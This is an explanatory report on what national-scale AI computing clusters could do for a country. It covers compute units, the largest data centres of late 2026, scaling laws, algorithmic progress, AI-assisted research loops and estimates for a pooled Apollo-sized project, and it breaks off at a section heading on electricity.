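# What a national-scale AI computing cluster could do for a country's military and economy

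## What is a national-scale AI cluster?

An AI computing cluster is a large group of specialised processors connected by a fast network so that they work almost as a single machine. Companies use clusters to build the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to run those models for customers. In September 2024 the largest single site had about 100,000 processors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such sites, estimates that by late November 2026 the largest had the computing power of almost 1.5 million of the same processors and an electrical capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, which is more than the city of San Diego's average electricity demand.

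In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Analysts disagree about how much a cluster on that scale would help a country's armed forces or its economy. Some expect size to decide who leads, while others think that data, organisation and the speed of adoption matter more. Following the argument requires knowing a few units and recognising that people use "national-scale" to mean quite different things.

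### Chips, operations and electricity

AI chips are built to multiply and add large tables of numbers very quickly. A single multiplication or addition of decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, performs about 1e15 FLOPs (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) per second when each number takes up 16 bits of memory. It runs about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers.

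Few of the largest sites contain only H100s. Google and Amazon design their own chips, Huawei makes the Ascend line in China, and Nvidia has since released faster chips. Analysts therefore convert each site's mix of chips into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the 8-bit speed of all the chips on a site and divides by the 8-bit speed of one H100, 1.979e15 operations per second. The result measures only arithmetic speed, so two sites with the same count can differ a good deal in memory and in the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect what the sites can do.

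A cluster's two main jobs are training and inference. During a training run, which takes weeks or months, the cluster works through enormous amounts of text and practice tasks and adjusts the billions of numbers, or parameters, that make up a model. In inference, it runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and every new user adds to the load. The same chips can do either job, and developers keep a share of them for experiments. A country needs training capacity to build a better model than anyone else's, and it needs inference capacity every day to use a model across its ministries and firms.

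Analysts describe the largest clusters in gigawatts, partly because electricity is hard to find in such quantities. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the draw of a server with eight H100s at 10,200 watts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts for the servers alone. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, calculates that a one-year delay in switching on a 100-megawatt American site would cost its owner $543 million over the site's life, more than the $441 million that a doubling of the electricity price would cost. Capital cost also rises with power. Epoch AI estimates it at $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works.

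Power figures for AI clusters usually refer to IT power, the capacity to supply the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent. Epoch AI puts the average draw at 60 to 80 per cent of the maximum, because chips sit idle at times and machines need maintenance.

### The size of a training run

Analysts measure a training run by the total number of operations it takes, which follows from four quantities:

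**training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical speed that chips achieve. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware breaks. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each capable of 1e15 FLOP per second, would perform 1e20 FLOP per second at full speed and 4e19 at 40 per cent utilisation. Over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.5e26 FLOP. Berg and Ho also assume 40 per cent utilisation and a 100-day run.

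Berg and Ho estimate that training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP. The cluster in the example could repeat that run in about six days. Berg and Ho put Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at around 4e26. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 is the first model above 1e26, ten times the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risks". Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5e26, for Grok 3's successor, Grok 4.

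These figures are reconstructions of varying quality. Epoch AI labels each estimate in its table of large models as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. It labels the 1.5e26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative, because the estimate is based on the likely size of earlier Claude models. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5e25 to 2e26. Developers have probably trained models with more compute since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives about 1.3e27 for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5" (also Anthropic's), but this is an outsider's inference.

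Any of these estimates can change by a factor of two depending on whether the chips use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same 100,000 chips would perform almost 7e26 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, so the 8-bit speed is the right one for sites it counts in H100 equivalents. At that speed, the largest site of late 2026 could perform about 1e28 FLOP in 100 days, about twenty times the estimate for Grok 4. That assumes one developer uses the whole site, but three currently share it.

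### The largest sites in late 2026

At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI had these five at the top of its ranking by power, all of them in the United States:

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
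| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI |

This order is recent. At the beginning of November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The order will change again. Epoch expects the largest upcoming site, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, to reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028.

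Ranking by computing speed instead of power puts Abilene ahead of New Carlisle, because Oracle's Nvidia chips perform more operations per watt than Amazon's Trainium2. A site's power in gigawatts is therefore only a rough guide to its computing speed. Abilene gets about 1,240 H100 equivalents from each megawatt and New Carlisle about 790. The Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gets about 480, based on the 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Better chips also explain why the record for computing capacity at one site has grown faster than the record for power. The computing record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the power record has doubled every ten, according to its *AI data centers*.

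The names in the last two columns often differ, and the tenant can be a competitor. Anthropic signed for all the capacity of SpaceXAI's older Memphis site in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). A site also differs from a cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they stand within roughly 10 kilometres of each other and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network connects them. A single cluster can also cover several sites. Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, spreads over three states (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*). Since an operator can divide a site among many jobs and customers, the site's total capacity is a poor guide to how much of it any one model received.

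### How outsiders estimate these figures

Companies disclose only some figures about their data centers, so Epoch AI uses outside evidence such as satellite images and permits. The images show when crews clear the land, when the roofs go on and how much cooling equipment stands around the buildings. Air-quality permits list backup generators and gas turbines. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, because a data center must remove the heat its equipment produces. Its statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, predicts cooling capacity from features such as the number and diameter of the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

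Analysts first estimated the power of Fairwater Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 1,000 megawatts, that means a range of about 700 to 1,400 megawatts.

Estimating a site's computing power requires a further inference about its chips. Where the chips are unknown, Epoch AI assumes that a site holds whatever its owner was buying about a quarter earlier, and divides the site's electrical power by what each of those chips draws. A wrong guess about the chips therefore makes the count wrong. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* listed a cut in the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents. The cut came from a change in the mix of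 chips, since the power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts.

The evidence for the three largest sites is uneven:

- **Colossus 2.** A stock-market filing by SpaceX gives processors and megawatts for successive phases. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) checked it in June against the visible cooling equipment, which could support about 850 megawatts, and the gas turbines, which could support about 900.
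- **Stargate Abilene.** Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) adds the last two from 1 November on the assumption that they took as long to fit out as an earlier building.
- **New Carlisle.** Amazon cools the buildings with outside air, so there are no cooling units to count. The latest 127 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) rest on a rule of thumb for how many months pass between a finished roof and a working building.

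Projections are even less reliable. In June, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus would pass a million H100 equivalents by October, but the figure at the end of November was 770,000. The database also covers only an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 per cent), so "largest" means largest known. The gaps matter less at the top of the list, because gigawatt sites are harder to overlook than small ones.

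### Three meanings of "national-scale"

The phrase often just means the largest private cluster in a country. In that sense, the United States has several and most countries have none. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle, and that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI site in operation. The size needed to qualify also keeps rising. They describe 100 megawatts as large but "no longer frontier-training scale", though a cluster not much bigger than that held the world record in September 2024. A cluster's location also doesn't determine who benefits from it. At the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Still, the definition based on location is the one that matters for what a cluster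 adds to an economy and for how long a country's lead in compute might last, because national totals are based on where sites are located.

A state can also own a cluster itself, though none of the five sites in the table is state-owned. China had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The European Union's AI Gigafactories would have public backing rather than public ownership. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that no construction had begun a year later. Ownership matters most in military and intelligence work, where secrecy limits whose machines an agency can use, but this does not settle whether a cluster the Pentagon builds for itself needs to be close to a gigawatt.

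The most ambitious meaning is a pooled national project. In Berg and Ho's definition, the government starts the project, private resources such as chips are combined under it, and spending on compute reaches a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. For the United States, that would be roughly $122 billion a year to match the Manhattan Project or $244 billion to match Apollo. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes one private programme worth $500 billion, with seven American sites. This spending does not amount to a national project, because rival firms divide the compute among themselves and no government directs it. How much faster a state could move depends on pooling, which Berg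 and Ho think could bring a training run of 2e29 FLOP within reach by the end of 2027.

Ownership matters a great deal for policy, though it doesn't affect how extra compute improves a model or how many copies of the model a cluster can run. Discussions of clusters as strategic assets use all three meanings. The commission that advised Congress wanted something close to a pooled project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues focus on location, arguing that the countries that host the buildout will shape who controls AI and how people use it. A government that accepts their argument would speed up permits and grid connections for private firms, while a government that wants a pooled project would have to take over those firms' chips, or at least the use of them.

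## How does a larger cluster produce more capable AI?

A developer with more chips can do a bigger pretraining run, in which a model learns from text, give the model more practice on tasks afterwards, or run more experiments to find better ways of doing both. Researchers outside AI companies have measured the returns to pretraining fairly well, but they have to infer the returns to practice and experiments from test scores, reported budgets and stock-market filings.

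### Pretraining and its power law

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) again and again across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the predictions less wrong. Researchers call the average error the loss. The usual way to predict it is a 2022 formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also take as their starting point:

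**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the size of the training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the text became. The other two terms are the extra error from having a finite model and a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of test runs.

The extra error shrinks more and more slowly as compute grows. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so ten times the compute lets a developer make each about 3.2 times larger. If both exponents were 0.3, for example, the extra error would fall to 71 per cent of its original value, because 3.2 to the power of 0.3 is about 1.4. A second tenfold increase would bring it to 50 per cent, and a third to 35 per cent. Each increase removes the same share of the remaining error but needs ten times as much compute as the one before.

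It is hard to tell from a model's loss how useful the model will be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives 179 models a capability number and 38 benchmarks a difficulty number on the same scale. A model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and its expected score follows an S-shaped curve, rising on easier benchmarks and falling on harder ones. GPT-4 is rated 1.60, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, is rated 2.65.

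On this scale, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues measured the slope within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models of the same generation share algorithms and data and differ mainly in size. On average, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though the estimate is 0.46 units for LLaMA 2 and only 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1.

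GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is a test of whether more compute produces a more capable model. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow starts from the claim that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and extrapolates a trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 falls on or above the trend line. Its Rosetta Stone score is 0.49 units higher than GPT-4's, while the extra compute alone should have added about 0.39.

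So pretraining delivered roughly what the trend predicted, but OpenAI may still have been disappointed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If GPT-5 had continued the hundredfold jumps between earlier GPT generations, its pretraining would have needed about 1e27 FLOP, but OpenAI reduced pretraining compute instead.

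### Practice after pretraining

After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn the raw model into something useful. Since September 2024, the most productive part of post-training has been reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This produces "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

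Before new post-training techniques arrived, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these techniques made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, while requiring a hundredth as much additional compute. They also let developers cut pretraining compute by about a factor of ten without losing performance. In the paper's example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million.

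GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, although it was the better model. OpenAI could have applied its new reinforcement learning techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and the practice tasks. Good reinforcement learning needs many well-designed practice tasks, which take months to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding.

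Developers could get these gains with little extra compute only for a limited time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it starts at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it matches pretraining after eight months. At that point, tripling the reinforcement learning doubles the compute for the whole run. For this reason, Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5 and that training runs would start growing again.

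Public evidence from 2026 on the returns to reinforcement learning is limited. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by economists and AI researchers, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that the scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so nobody outside the companies can write a formula like the one for pretraining. Outsiders do have the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled version of the Rosetta Stone measure. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

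The timing suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole difference. Ho and colleagues find that progress on their scale sped up from about 0.35 units a year to 0.69, and they date the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Their method for detecting accelerations is crude, however, and falsely detected one in 38 per cent of simulated cases where nothing had changed. Some of the gain from reasoning also shifts computation from training to use, because a model that reasons at length needs more computation for every answer.

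### Most of the compute goes to experiments

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes only a small part of the compute that goes into developing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The rest paid for test runs, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

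The $5 billion is Epoch AI's estimate, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. Those documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research compute over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and counted $2 billion for research. The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the broad conclusion would hold even if any one assumption were badly wrong.

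It also holds for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which publish most of their models and disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6 per cent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the cost, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs leave chips idle during experiments.

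Experiments take so much computing power partly because small tests can mislead. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, describes ideas that look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer therefore has to test a promising idea on a nearly full-sized model before risking a final training run on it.

Total compute is therefore a better guide to what a developer can do than the size of its largest run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for its flagship model shrank. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total planned spending on compute at about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A government that built a gigawatt cluster and used it only for one record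 run would be copying the part of OpenAI's work that took about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. The 2e29 FLOP that Berg and Ho think possible by the end of 2027 is likewise for a single run, and the experiments that would make that run worth attempting would need additional compute.

### Effective compute

Experiments pay off when they make compute go further. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, then a run on the same cluster is worth three of the old runs. Researchers express this as:

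**effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain**

The efficiency gain comes from better data as well as better algorithms, although researchers usually call all of it algorithmic progress. Estimates of its growth range from about 3× to about 60× per year. The highest is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

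| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Pretraining only, models of 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | Models at the frontier of capability, mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | A best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for its forecast of 20× | How cheaply others can repeat a result |

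Unlike the other figures, the MIRI figures measure catch-up progress, which is the rate at which the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods let a leading developer do something new. Catch-up should be faster, partly because a follower can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the original BERT's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. This kind of copying, known as distillation, can't produce a capability that no model has yet. The frontier rate is the relevant one for a country that wants the best model in the world, while the catch-up rate affects how long it could stay ahead.

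The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 3× estimate leaves out post-training, so it misses the reasoning techniques that let GPT-5 overtake a larger model. MIRI's data include those techniques, which arrived during the period it covers, 2023 to 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives two more figures alongside the low estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues found about 3× by working from prices and correcting for cheaper hardware.

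All of these numbers are less certain than they look. Ho and colleagues estimate how much capability a model gains from extra compute alone and attribute the remaining gain, about 0.30 units a year, to better methods. Dividing this by 0.168, the slope of capability against the natural log of compute, gives 1.77. Raising *e* to that power gives about 6, meaning that better methods add as much capability each year as a sixfold increase in compute. Estimating the slope from LLaMA 2 alone lowers that factor to 4, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone raises it to 20.

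MIRI's method is simpler and noisier. For each score on a composite of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. In the full post, the slopes for different scores range from about 2× a year to almost 30,000×. The median is 16×, which is a safer figure than the weighted average, the 60× in the post's title. A critic objected that two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were responsible for the result because their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing both lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but did not accept that the method was reliable.

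A better training method may help more on a bigger cluster. Gundlach and colleagues trained an older type of language model, the LSTM, and a modern transformer at a range of sizes. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Extending the trend to 1e23 FLOP would imply a gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text. That figure is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. But if the pattern is right, a good part of the past decade's "algorithmic" progress came from building clusters large enough to make use of a few good ideas.

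Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. After that, a country with a fixed stock of chips would stop making progress, even if it had brilliant researchers. Nobody claims the real relationship is this strict. Better data could also get around the limit. Epoch AI points out that capabilities rose a good deal in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

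### What ten times the compute buys

Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 ECI points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so ten times the compute is worth about a year of recent progress. The Rosetta Stone paper implies a smaller gain of about eight months, because on its scale a tenfold increase adds 0.39 units and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI moved the ECI to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026 (*Our latest work*), so current scores may differ somewhat from the older scores behind these estimates.

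Ho and colleagues also convert these units into the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their conversion, a gain of 0.39 units makes the task about four times longer. If a model could do work that takes a person a day, the same recipe with ten times the compute should do work that takes about four days. The conversion fits past models well but not perfectly, and the different LLaMA slopes would put the factor between about 3 and 5.5.

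Better software can substitute for some computing power. If efficiency improves 3× a year, ten times the compute is equivalent to about two years of better methods, and if it improves 10× a year, to one year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could close the gap in that time only if the leader's methods stood still, and in practice both developers' methods improve at once.

Bigger training runs account for only part of recent progress. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, including o3, the OpenAI reasoning model of April 2025. On the Rosetta Stone scale, o3 is 0.91 units above GPT-4. Tripling the compute should have added at most about 0.18, or a fifth of the gain. The rest came from better data, reinforcement learning and other improvements in method. Developers found those improvements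 through experiments that used far more compute than the final runs did, so compute still matters, but a state can't get the whole gain just by buying a bigger run.

The largest AI cluster grew about fifteenfold between September 2024 and November 2026. If one developer had used all of it for every record training run, that growth would have added about 17 ECI points, compared with about 30 for the frontier trend over the same period. No developer did this, so the growth of single sites contributed at most about 17 points through final training runs.

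A larger cluster can also produce disappointing models without good methods. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute and did not clearly beat competitors' best models. To use extra chips well, a developer needs a matching supply of good training text, well-made practice tasks and people who know which experiments to run. A new national project might have to build up the last two from nothing.

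The points on these scales do not measure everything a government might want. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of the work that matters economically. Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predict, and worse on one that involves images.

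### AI researchers on the same cluster

If better methods multiply the value of compute, a developer can also use the cluster to look for them. The developer runs many copies of a model that is good at AI research, and the copies find more efficient algorithms. Effective compute rises without more chips, the next model is better at research, and the process repeats. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

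Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition. Progress would accelerate without any growth in people or chips if:

**return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1**

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to triple each year, so the return is 1. Better algorithms add the same 6.5 ECI points for every 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. Each additional point must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

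Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with reported productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 per cent a point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point.

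The threshold depends on disputed estimates of software progress, and the calculation above uses the lowest, 3× a year. With 6× and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, roughly equal to the generous survey figure. With Epoch AI's guess of 10×, it falls to about 7 per cent, and the generous figure is above it. The METR figure is below the threshold in every case. However, research effort has probably started to grow much faster than threefold a year, which lowers the return to research and so raises the threshold. The conclusion that the loop is too weak is reasonable on present evidence, but it rests on a few numbers that nobody outside the companies can check.

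The loop seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this is a weak measure of research, since an agent can easily write more code than a problem needs. When Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

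Limited computing power is one of several things that could still hold the loop back. AI agents doing research need chips both to run on and for their experiments, and both come out of the same cluster. If research needs the two in fairly fixed proportions, cleverer agents will spend more of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far developers can replace experimental compute with labour, but their results were inconclusive.

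Progress is also limited if AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose that half of the cost of training comes from steps that AI agents can make more efficient and half from steps that they can't. Even if the agents reduced the cost of their half to zero, training would only become twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then slow down until someone improved the other half. Some steps also have little room left to improve. A program that already uses chips at 50 per cent of their theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

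Agents will probably make the fastest progress on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making code run faster or raising a benchmark score. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could become much better at optimising AI while improving slowly at work with no clear test of success, including much military planning and public administration.

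An Epoch AI analysis weighs the same considerations and concludes that an explosion in software progress probably won't happen, mainly because of the compute bottleneck. It still puts the chance of a gain of five orders of magnitude in a year at roughly 15 per cent. If AI researchers run short of chips before they run short of ideas, a developer with more chips gets more out of the same model, so cluster size matters a great deal even without such an explosion. If ideas are the scarce input, a developer with a much smaller cluster and a good enough model could make the same discoveries.

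## How much faster could a national project move?

If chips limit progress more than ideas do, a government could save time by pooling many companies' chips to train one model. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed this to Congress on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, it was the first of 32 recommendations, and the goal was artificial general intelligence, which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The commission wanted companies as partners but offered no specific funding plan.

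Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted such a project in *The Project* (2024), an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of it by 2027 or 2028, and didn't think the government would have to nationalise any companies. He thought cloud companies, AI developers and the government might form a joint venture under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

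Washington has done much less than that so far. The White House's Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy and has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump at the end of September, promising internal controls and outside audits, and have since met government officials about the next steps, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The Genesis Mission, which the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents as the flagship programme for AI in science, links 15 federal agencies with industry and the national laboratories. None of these programmes appears to pool private chips.

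### What an Apollo-sized budget buys

Berg and Ho worked out in July 2025 what a pooled project could achieve if money and political support were ample. At the peak of the Apollo programme the United States spent 0.8 per cent of national income on NASA, which would now be $244 billion a year. They let the project spend that much for three years, with a fifth of it going on things other than hardware. A dollar spent on H100s in 2025 bought about 2.2e10 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. They expected this to improve by 30 per cent a year, so the second year's money buys 1.3 times as much as the first year's, and the third year's buys 1.69 times as much:

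**$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 2.2e10 ≈ 1.7e22 FLOP per second**

A cluster as fast as about 17 million H100s would perform 1.2e29 FLOP in 100 days, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers to double the speed.

Berg and Ho also approached the question from the supply side. They extended the growth in Nvidia's sales to American buyers, added the $99 billion of hardware already in the country, and arrived at about 27 million H100 equivalents. They estimated that a 100-day run on those chips would total about 3e29 FLOP, but did not show the calculation. At their own assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the run would total 1.8e29 FLOP, close to their headline figure of 2e29. Reaching 3e29 would require the chips to run at about 65 per cent of their theoretical speed.

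The difference between a run of 1.2e29 FLOP and one of 3e29 changes the time saved by only eight months. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Starting from the 4e26 FLOP of Grok 3 in early 2025, that trend reaches about 2e28 FLOP by the end of 2027. The smaller run would then be about 15 months ahead of the trend, and the larger about 23 months.

### What pooling adds and what building adds

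Berg and Ho estimate that pooling compute would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much as the largest developer has, even if nobody built anything faster. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is about a year's growth. It would add nine or ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, equal to eight to nine months of recent frontier progress.

The rest of their tenfold gain doesn't come from extra building either. American buyers were already on course to own the 27 million chips, and Berg and Ho point out that the Apollo-sized budget is in line with that trend. The remaining factor of about two seems to come from giving nearly all the chips to one run, which no company does. To gain from new building, a government would have to get more chips made, or get sites running sooner, than the companies would have.

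Data on sites in late 2026 allow a rough check on the pooling figure. The five largest known American sites together hold about 4.85 million H100 equivalents, 3.3 times as many as the largest alone. In 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, all five together could complete a run of about 3.3e28 FLOP, a sixth of the headline figure. Adding smaller sites would raise the multiple above 3.3, so 4 to 5 times is plausible.

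A pooled run would also take those chips away from their customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns almost $200 million a month. At that rate, using the five sites, which total about 4.4 gigawatts, for 100 days would cost around $29 billion in lost revenue. A government also can't simply add up the chip counts, because New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own chips and Abilene on Nvidia's, and engineers would have to adapt the training software to both.

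### The electricity estimate is probably too low

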